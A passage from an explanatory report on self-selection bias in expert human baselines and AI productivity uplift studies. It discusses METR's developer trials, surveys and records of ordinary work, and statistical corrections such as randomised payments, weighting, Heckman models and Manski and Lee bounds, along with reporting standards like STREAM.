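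These averages weight every task equally, but a total of hours would give long tasks more weight. If 30 of 100 tasks are withheld, and the withheld tasks take 10 hours each without AI while the submitted ones take 2, then all 100 take 440 hours without AI and about 284 with it. AI would then save 35% of the developer's time, about twice the 17.8% average per task.

### Is the estimate a lower bound?

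METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers. That would be true if AI sped up the missing people and tasks more than the ones METR measured, which is a form of selection on gains. METR inferred this difference from developers' expectations, but the first trial gives good reason to distrust those. Developers in that trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and it slowed them down by 19%.

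However, METR's argument depends on tasks with higher expected savings having higher actual savings, not on the forecasts being right on average. This was true in the first trial, where the slowdown shrank as the forecast saving rose. On the third of tasks where developers expected the largest savings (at least a third of their time), AI did not slow them down.

An independent reanalysis of the second trial's public data found something similar. AI saved about 6% of the time overall, with savings of about 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour and about 5% on the rest. The analyst chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting, partly because it gave a larger difference, so the real difference may be smaller.

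Both results support METR's view of the direction of the bias from withheld tasks, but they don't suggest that the bias is large. In the first trial, developers who expected to save a third of their time or more saved roughly nothing. If AI would save 12% on the withheld 30% of tasks, the average saving in the earlier example would be 6.4% instead of 17.8%. But a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without it may be unlike any that developers submitted, and neither trial can measure AI's effect on tasks that nobody submitted.

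The same reanalysis included a deliberately generous scenario in which half of the developers and tasks were missing, and the missing half resembled the high end of the measured results. The estimated saving in this scenario was about 20%. Because the scenario relied on the single developer with the largest estimated gain, 25%, the result is better treated as a test of how much selection could matter than as an estimate of the true effect.

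Less is known about the developers who declined. In the first trial, AI slowed people about equally whether or not they had used Cursor, the AI code editor that METR provided. Only one developer had more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, and AI sped that person up. METR pointed out that people who rely on AI for a long time may also get worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful in a trial.

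People may also refuse to give up AI because it makes work easier, even if not faster. After the first trial, 69% of developers kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed most of them down. In the second, one developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Walking is both slower and more tiring, but a trial that times tasks measures only the difference in speed. If many of the missing developers mainly wanted to avoid the effort, their time savings could be no larger than anyone else's.

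Other problems could push the estimate either way. Some developers did unrelated work while waiting for an AI agent to finish, and found it hard to report how long each task had taken. Their reports would make AI look slower than it was if they counted all the waiting time, and faster if they left out the time spent checking on the agent. Developers also told METR that code quality and the amount of testing or documentation differed between the two conditions. An estimate that is biased downwards can also come out too high by chance. It is reasonable to read METR's result as probably too low, but the evidence is not strong enough to call it a lower bound.

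### The pay cut

METR cut developers' pay at the same time that the AI tools and the mix of projects changed. Based on interviews and surveys, it believes developers refused mainly because they had come to expect more from AI, but it accepts that lower pay probably contributed. A pay cut can drive away the developers who are most optimistic about AI even if no one's opinion of AI changes.

A developer might have ten tasks that would each take 2 hours with AI. The developer would do these tasks for their own project anyway, so joining the trial adds only the extra time needed to do five of them without AI. The developer is paid by the hour for all the work, and can weigh the total pay against the extra hours.

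| Saving the developer expects from AI | Extra hours | Pay per extra hour at $150 an hour | Pay per extra hour at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | $1,350 | $450 |
| 50% | 10 | $450 | $150 |
| 90% | 90 | $183 | $61 |

A developer who wants at least $100 for each hour lost by working without AI would join at the old rate however much time they expected AI to save. At the new rate, the same developer would join if they expected AI to save 20% or 50% of their time, but refuse if they expected it to save 90%. METR therefore can't tell from the refusals how much developers' opinions of AI had changed. It could have learned more by offering different rates to randomly chosen groups of developers and comparing who accepted.

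### Designs that ask less of participants

For future research, METR has proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps at higher pay, which might persuade more developers to work without AI for a while. It has also proposed assigning a fixed task, which would stop developers from withholding tasks they dread doing without AI but would lose the main advantage of the earlier trials, that people did their own real work.

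METR also considered assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. That would ease some of the problems with tasks, but developers who are unwilling to do half their work without AI will probably be even less willing to risk doing all of it without AI. It would also make effects harder to detect, because differences in skill between developers would no longer cancel out. METR's other ideas were surveys, records of ordinary work and tests of what AI can do on its own, none of which would require anyone to stop using AI.

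#### Asking people instead

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It found them mainly through GitHub, X, academic directories, and its own staff and their professional networks. About 70% received payment, averaging $200. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded. At that rate, Bethlehem's formula puts the maximum bias among the people recruited by email at seven standard deviations. The response rate among staff and their contacts was much higher.

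The typical respondent reported being 3 times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR warned that people who start and finish such a survey may have thought unusually hard about AI or have unusual views on using it. So the survey may have attracted too many AI enthusiasts, whereas the second trial put them off. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined, possibly because they knew the first trial had found that developers overestimate AI's benefit.

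METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. A larger sample would not fix this kind of error, because it comes from how people judge their own work.

The median survey respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because the answers varied widely and it had to estimate salaries with an AI model. One of its suggestions for a future survey is to actually take away some respondents' access for a month, though some people would presumably refuse to take part again.

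#### Using records of ordinary work

Researchers who study records of everyday work don't need volunteers to give up AI. METR (2026) estimated time savings from transcripts of its own technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The analysis used 5,305 transcripts, according to METR's *Notes*. The transcripts contain only tasks that people chose to do with AI, so the researcher treats the time savings as a soft upper bound on the true uplift. The second trial, by contrast, was missing many of the tasks its participants most wanted AI for. The two results come from different people doing different work, so the true uplift doesn't necessarily lie between them.

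Time savings can mislead partly because AI changes which tasks people do. In METR's example, someone spends a tenth of the week making a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI has no effect on the rest of the week, that person seems to be 3.9 times as fast (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30). But the website may not have been worth making without AI, so the person's work may not have become 3.9 times as valuable.

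METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate did not require volunteers, but it depends on assumptions about the code and applies to a single company. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

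Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared changes at firms that had adopted the tools with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise as much, partly because reviewing the code took longer with AI agents. This design depends on firms' decisions to adopt the tools rather than individuals' decisions to volunteer. The comparison could still be biased if the firms that adopted early were already improving faster or expected to benefit more.

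#### Comparing two AI models

METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), still randomizes participants, but between two AI models, so nobody is asked to work without AI. Participants used either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of active work to try to speed up the same program for training an AI model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast.

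This design removes the reason participants had for refusing in the second trial, and because the task is fixed, they can't withhold tasks. Volunteers may still be better or worse than others at using a new model well. The experiment also compares one AI model with another, so it doesn't measure uplift over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as they are without AI, and the gains multiplied, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. But to measure the speedup from Opus 4.6, METR would again have to find people willing to work without AI.

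## How the bias can be reduced, bounded or reported

Organisers can try to reduce the bias by asking less of participants, as METR has begun to do, or by changing whom they invite and what they pay. They can also try to correct for self-selection when they analyse the results, but most corrections need either more people than expert studies have or an assumption that nobody can check. A full record of recruitment needs neither, although it doesn't remove any bias.

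### Choosing whom to invite

Organisers first have to define the target population more precisely than "virologists", for example as "everyone licensed to direct a clinical virology laboratory in this country". This takes almost no effort and often points to a sampling frame, in this case the licence register.

Organisers who have a frame can draw names from it at random and write to those people directly. Ruth then has the same chance of an invitation as a professor who reads AI mailing lists, and the organisers know how many people declined. But a frame can leave people out: a list of recent authors would miss Ruth if she doesn't publish, and a licence register would miss university researchers who never handle patient samples. If organisers draw papers at random and write to their authors, someone with 20 papers is also about 20 times as likely to be picked as someone with one. They should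 turn the list of papers into a list of people before drawing from it.

Random invitation removes bias only if the people who accept resemble those who decline. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Selection in Surveys*, using a Norwegian survey about the COVID-19 lockdown. The national statistics agency invited a random sample of 10,000 adults from contact details covering almost the whole population, and nearly half of those it invited online took part. Official records of jobs and earnings also covered the people who did not take part. In the group offered the largest reward, 58% of participants had a job after the lockdown began, about 8 percentage points more than in the population, so the sample was skewed despite the broad coverage and high response rate.

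Where no sampling frame exists, organisers can use several recruitment channels and record which one each participant came through. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the team invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25. Seven came from literature searches, eight from conference workshops, and ten from professional networks and referrals. The team also asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them, which takes little effort and counteracts homophily. However, the recruitment section doesn't break down invitations by channel, so readers can't tell whether strangers refused more often than acquaintances.

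Recording how participants were recruited is less useful if the recruitment channels also differ in other ways. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) recruited 24 healthcare professionals through a commercial panel, which paid them $42 each, and recruited others directly for $25 each. If the two groups had behaved differently, the cause could have been the channel or the pay.

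Recruiting until the results stabilise doesn't remove the bias. *PICon* (2026) recruited 63 people for a human baseline through five waves of snowball sampling, stopping once the averages had stabilised. The paper acknowledges that the sample still leaned towards Koreans. A stable average suggests that adding more people from the same network would change little, but people outside that network could still give different results.

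### Offering different payments

Organisers can detect some self-selection by randomly varying the payment they offer. Larger offers attract people who would otherwise have declined. If willingness to join is unrelated to the results, participants who were offered more should do as well on average as those who were offered less.

In the Norwegian survey, each person had a randomly assigned chance, from zero to 10%, of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Among people with no chance of a reward, 45.7% took part, compared with 51.6% of those with a 7% or 10% chance. The two groups' answers also differed. Of the participants with no chance of a reward, 7.5% had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those with the higher chances. Comparing the groups this way requires no information about people who did not take part.

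It also allows a calculation. Suppose organisers offer $200 to a random half of a list of specialists and $400 to the other half. At $200, 20% join and average 60 points. At $400, 30% join and average 58. Anyone who would accept $200 would presumably accept $400, so of every 30 people who join at the higher price, 20 would have joined anyway and average 60. The other ten must average

(30 × 58 − 20 × 60) / 10 = 54

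The more reluctant specialists score lower, so those who refused both offers may score lower still.

Dutz and colleagues estimated that in Norway, 32% of the people who took part only because of the reward had lost work or been furloughed, compared with 3% of those who would have taken part without one. They found no significant differences between the two groups in age, gender, immigration status or schooling, so comparing demographics would not have revealed the difference in job loss.

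Paying more also made the sample less representative. Before the lockdown, participants with no reward had earned 18% more than the population, and those with the best chances of a reward had earned 30% more. After these findings, J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, changed its advice to stress that a high response rate doesn't guarantee a small bias. An AI company that raises its fee until enough virologists accept could end up with a less representative sample too.

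Offering participants different payments need not cost more, because organisers can divide an existing budget unevenly, according to BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago. But the method assumes that money affects only who joins, and on a difficult test someone earning $400 may try harder than someone earning $200. Organisers could avoid this by raising everyone's pay to $400 after they have agreed to take part. This would also be fairer to colleagues who compare fees, but it would eliminate the saving.

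### Weighting the results

If organisers know the make-up of the profession, they can give more weight to groups that are underrepresented in their sample. Half of the 1,000 imaginary specialists belong to a professional network, but 100 of the 110 volunteers do. Network members average 60 points and outsiders 40. Weighting each group by its share of the profession gives the correct average, 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50, instead of the unweighted 58.2.

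However, the result becomes less precise, because ten outsiders now supply half of it. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error would be 3.3 points, compared with 1.9 if each group had 55 volunteers.

Weighting assumes that, within each group, the people who joined resemble those who didn't. Enthusiasm for AI can easily break this assumption. In the earlier example where four fifths of the volunteers were AI enthusiasts, the measured gain was 25 points instead of 10. If enthusiasts were equally common among the hospital and university volunteers, weighting the volunteers to match the true split between the two workplaces would leave the measured gain at 25. The organisers could ask volunteers how they feel about AI, but no licence register records how the rest of the profession feels.

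Weighting can even increase the bias. Suppose half of all virologists work in universities and average 60 on a test, while the other half work in hospitals and average 40, so the true average is 50. A study attracts 80 typical university virologists and only 20 hospital virologists, who are unusually research-minded and average 65. The unweighted average is 61. Weighting the two workplaces equally raises it to 62.5, because the unusual hospital virologists now count for more.

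In a similar case in Norway, a survey overestimated the share of people who had lost their jobs by 2.1 percentage points among participants with the best chances of a reward. Weighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling raised the error to 4.6 points. The true rate was about 9%.

### Estimating what the missing people would score

James Heckman's selection model, from 1979, tries to correct for traits that nobody measured. One equation predicts whether a person joins, and another predicts the person's score. Neither prediction is perfect, and the model assumes that the errors in the two follow a joint bell curve. If people who are surprisingly willing to join also score surprisingly well, the errors correlate, and the joiners' average is too high:

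joiners' average = population average + c × λ

Here c measures how strongly willingness to join is linked to score, and λ depends only on the share of people who join. It is 1.40 when 20% join and 1.16 when 30% do.

One participation rate isn't enough to work out both c and the population average. The model therefore needs something that changes who joins without affecting scores, such as a randomly assigned payment. Without it, the answer depends entirely on the exact shape of the bell curve. The $200 and $400 offers give two equations, 60 = average + 1.40c and 58 = average + 1.16c, so c ≈ 8.3 and the population average is about 48.

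That answer still depends on the bell curve, because 70% of the specialists refused both offers. Other assumptions fit the same data equally well:

| Assumption about willingness and scores | Estimated population average |
|---|---|
| People who refused both offers score like those who joined only for $400 | 55 |
| Willingness and scores follow Heckman's bell curve | 48 |
| Scores fall steadily, by 4 points for each further tenth of the profession in order of reluctance | 44 |

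Dutz and colleagues could compare such estimates with the true figures. Before the lockdown, 57% of Norwegian adults had a job. The estimate was 83% using Heckman's model and 77% using a straight-line assumption.

They suspect that the models failed because people stay away for different reasons. Some see the invitation but decline because the reward is too small, and they may be busier and better paid than average. Others never notice the invitation and may be less likely to have a job. In virology, the first group might include heads of department, and the second might include Ruth, if her hospital's spam filter caught the email. Researchers would learn little about Ruth from how heads of department respond to a larger fee.

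Reminders can help with people who miss the first message. *A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) extrapolates from the difference between early and late respondents to people who never respond. The method needs only reply dates, which most organisers already have. But in Norway, a reminder brought in people who earned less and were less likely to be employed, while the rewards tended to bring in people who earned more and were more likely to be employed, so using either alone could mislead. Dutz and colleagues built a model that uses both, and its estimates came closer to the official figures.

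### Working out the range of possible answers

Organisers can calculate the full range of results consistent with the data, without guessing how the missing people would score. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach. Suppose 30% of a random sample of specialists respond, and 70% of those respondents pass a test. Respondents who passed then make up 21% of the sample, and non-respondents make up 70%. The true pass rate for the whole sample is therefore between 21%, if no non-respondents would have passed, and 91%, if all of them would have.

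These Manski bounds require no assumption about why people stayed away, but they are always as wide as the missing share. They are wider for uplift, because AI could raise or lower the missing people's pass rate. If AI raised the pass rate among the 30% who took part by 20 percentage points, the average effect across the whole group could be anything from −64 to +76 points. For employment in Norway, the bounds ran from 30% to 83%, a range that contained the true rate but would have been little use to a government.

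Organisers can narrow the range by stating which pass rates they consider plausible for the missing specialists. If they think between 50% and 80% would pass, the overall rate lies between 56% and 77%. A reader who disagrees with those limits can recalculate with others.

Lee bounds, which the economist David Lee proposed in 2009, deal with uneven attrition in a randomised trial. Suppose 100 people work with AI and 100 without it. In the AI group, 90 finish and 54 of them (60%) succeed. In the other group, 75 finish and 30 of them (40%) succeed. The apparent uplift is 20 points, but the AI group probably includes about 15 people who would have quit without AI.

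Nobody knows which 15 they are, so the method calculates the success rate for the two extreme cases. If all 15 succeeded, removing them leaves 39 successes among 75 people, or 52%. If all 15 failed, removing them leaves 54 successes among 75, or 72%. The uplift for the people who would finish either way is therefore between 12 and 32 percentage points.

Lee bounds assume here that working without AI makes some people quit and that nobody quits because they have it. This is plausible for programmers who hate working without AI, but less plausible if some participants find the AI tiresome. The bounds also describe only people who joined the trial. They could have helped METR with unfinished tasks, but not with developers who refused to take part or tasks that developers never submitted.

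### Why small samples limit every method

Expert studies are usually too small for these corrections to work well. Suppose the organisers in the payment example send 100 invitations at each price, so 20 people join at $200 and 30 at $400. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, the two-point difference between the groups has a margin of error of 5.7 points. Using the ends of that range in Heckman's model, with the first group's average kept at 60, gives a population average anywhere from about 15 to 81. The organisers would need about 3,300 invitations and 800 completed tests to have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point difference, and some specialities have fewer than 3,300 members.

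Even the Norwegian survey was too small to estimate some figures precisely. By its estimate, 102% of the people who joined only for the reward had jobs before the lockdown, an impossible figure with a standard error of 20 percentage points.

Weighting is also difficult with small samples. Two types of workplace, three levels of seniority and four regions make 24 combinations, so a baseline of 24 experts would average one person per combination. Lee bounds become very wide in groups of ten. If nine people finish with AI and six of them succeed, while six finish without it and three succeed, the uplift could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percentage points, before allowing for chance.

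*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an uplift study in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 papers. It acknowledges that the sample was too small to investigate how the benefit of AI varied and that the participants may not be representative. Reweighting could not correct either problem with so few participants.

Organisers can avoid favouritism by drawing names at random from a register, and this works as well for 20 names as for 2,000. A sample of 20 will give imprecise results, and refusals can still bias them, but the organisers won't have added bias by inviting people they know.

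### What reporting standards ask for

Organisers who can't remove the bias can still give readers enough information to judge it. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* draws on this paper to recommend that researchers calculate in advance the sample size they need, plan recruitment with selection bias in mind, and report comparable statistics for people and models.

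STREAM has 28 criteria, and a report can earn full, half or no marks on each. For a human baseline, stating the number of people and their qualifications earns half marks. Full marks also require a brief description of how the developer recruited them and of any likely source of bias, such as drawing all the experts from one research group. A developer can therefore get half marks without revealing how it recruited the participants. The criterion also doesn't require developers to report how many people declined.

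Other criteria cover how much time people had, what tools they could use and what motivated them to do well. These details can matter as much as recruitment. In *HumanVQA*, people's accuracy on questions about images ranged from 67% to 81%, depending on how long they could look at the image and whether they read the question first.

An appendix to STREAM gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, such as documenting recruitment and exploring how a convenience sample may have affected the results. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer can get full marks with a badly skewed baseline if they describe it honestly.

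### Are developers and researchers following them?

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three companies' reports from spring 2025. On the benchmarks each documented best, the reports at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria (OpenAI's o3), 11 of 23 (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) and 5 of 19 (Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro). The Gemini report left out human experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added published ones, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

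All three reports came out before STREAM, so they give a baseline but can't show whether the standard has changed anything. Reed and colleagues also chose companies that were already among the most open.

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,603 papers from 2018–2025 in which people labelled text, judged a model's output or set a human baseline. Reporting improved over that period. Leading language technology conferences introduced a reporting checklist about halfway through, but this doesn't prove that the checklist caused the improvement. Papers often described recruitment and expertise but left out pay and demographics, especially when people were evaluating models.

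In the *HumanVQA* audit, 28 of 101 benchmark reports gave a human score without the number of participants, which is about the easiest detail to include.

Official guidance also has gaps. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends statistically robust human baselines. But it excludes uplift studies, red teaming and expert assessment from its scope, and refers readers to the research organisation RAND for advice on uplift.

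### "We can't afford a representative sample"

Organisers can reasonably object that representative samples of experts cost too much. Jaffe and Sherburn's attempts cost $9,123 on average. At that rate, one attempt each by 100 randomly chosen machine-learning researchers would cost over $900,000. Developers also test models on tight schedules before release, which leaves little time to follow up with experts who haven't replied.

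The objection is weaker for short tasks. Liu and colleagues paid $200 a task, and at that rate 100 biologists doing one task each would cost $20,000 in fees. Whatever the fee, the objection doesn't excuse poor records. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reports in one sentence that the researchers asked 33 organisations to pass on an invitation and that nine agreed. The developers of STREAM wrote sample answers for their own criteria, and many took only a few sentences. *Studying People to Study AI* warns about its missing sceptics in little more space.

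Organisers often already collect data they could use to compare people who finish a study with eligible people who drop out. Gupta and colleagues, for example, asked registrants about their studies, age and experience with language models before choosing participants. Comparing the two groups' answers would take almost no extra work. A reply form could also ask people who decline why they did so and how often they use AI. To protect their privacy, the organisers could publish only totals.

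An invented record for a baseline of 25 virologists shows how much a small table can reveal:

| Recruitment channel | Invited | Joined | Finished | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff contacts | 40 | 16 | 15 | 66 |
| Random draw from a professional society | 400 | 12 | 10 | 52 |

The overall average is 60.4. The table shows that the staff's contacts raise this figure, and that 97% of invited society members never joined. It can't show what those members would have scored, but the organisers could compile the table from their own emails in an afternoon.
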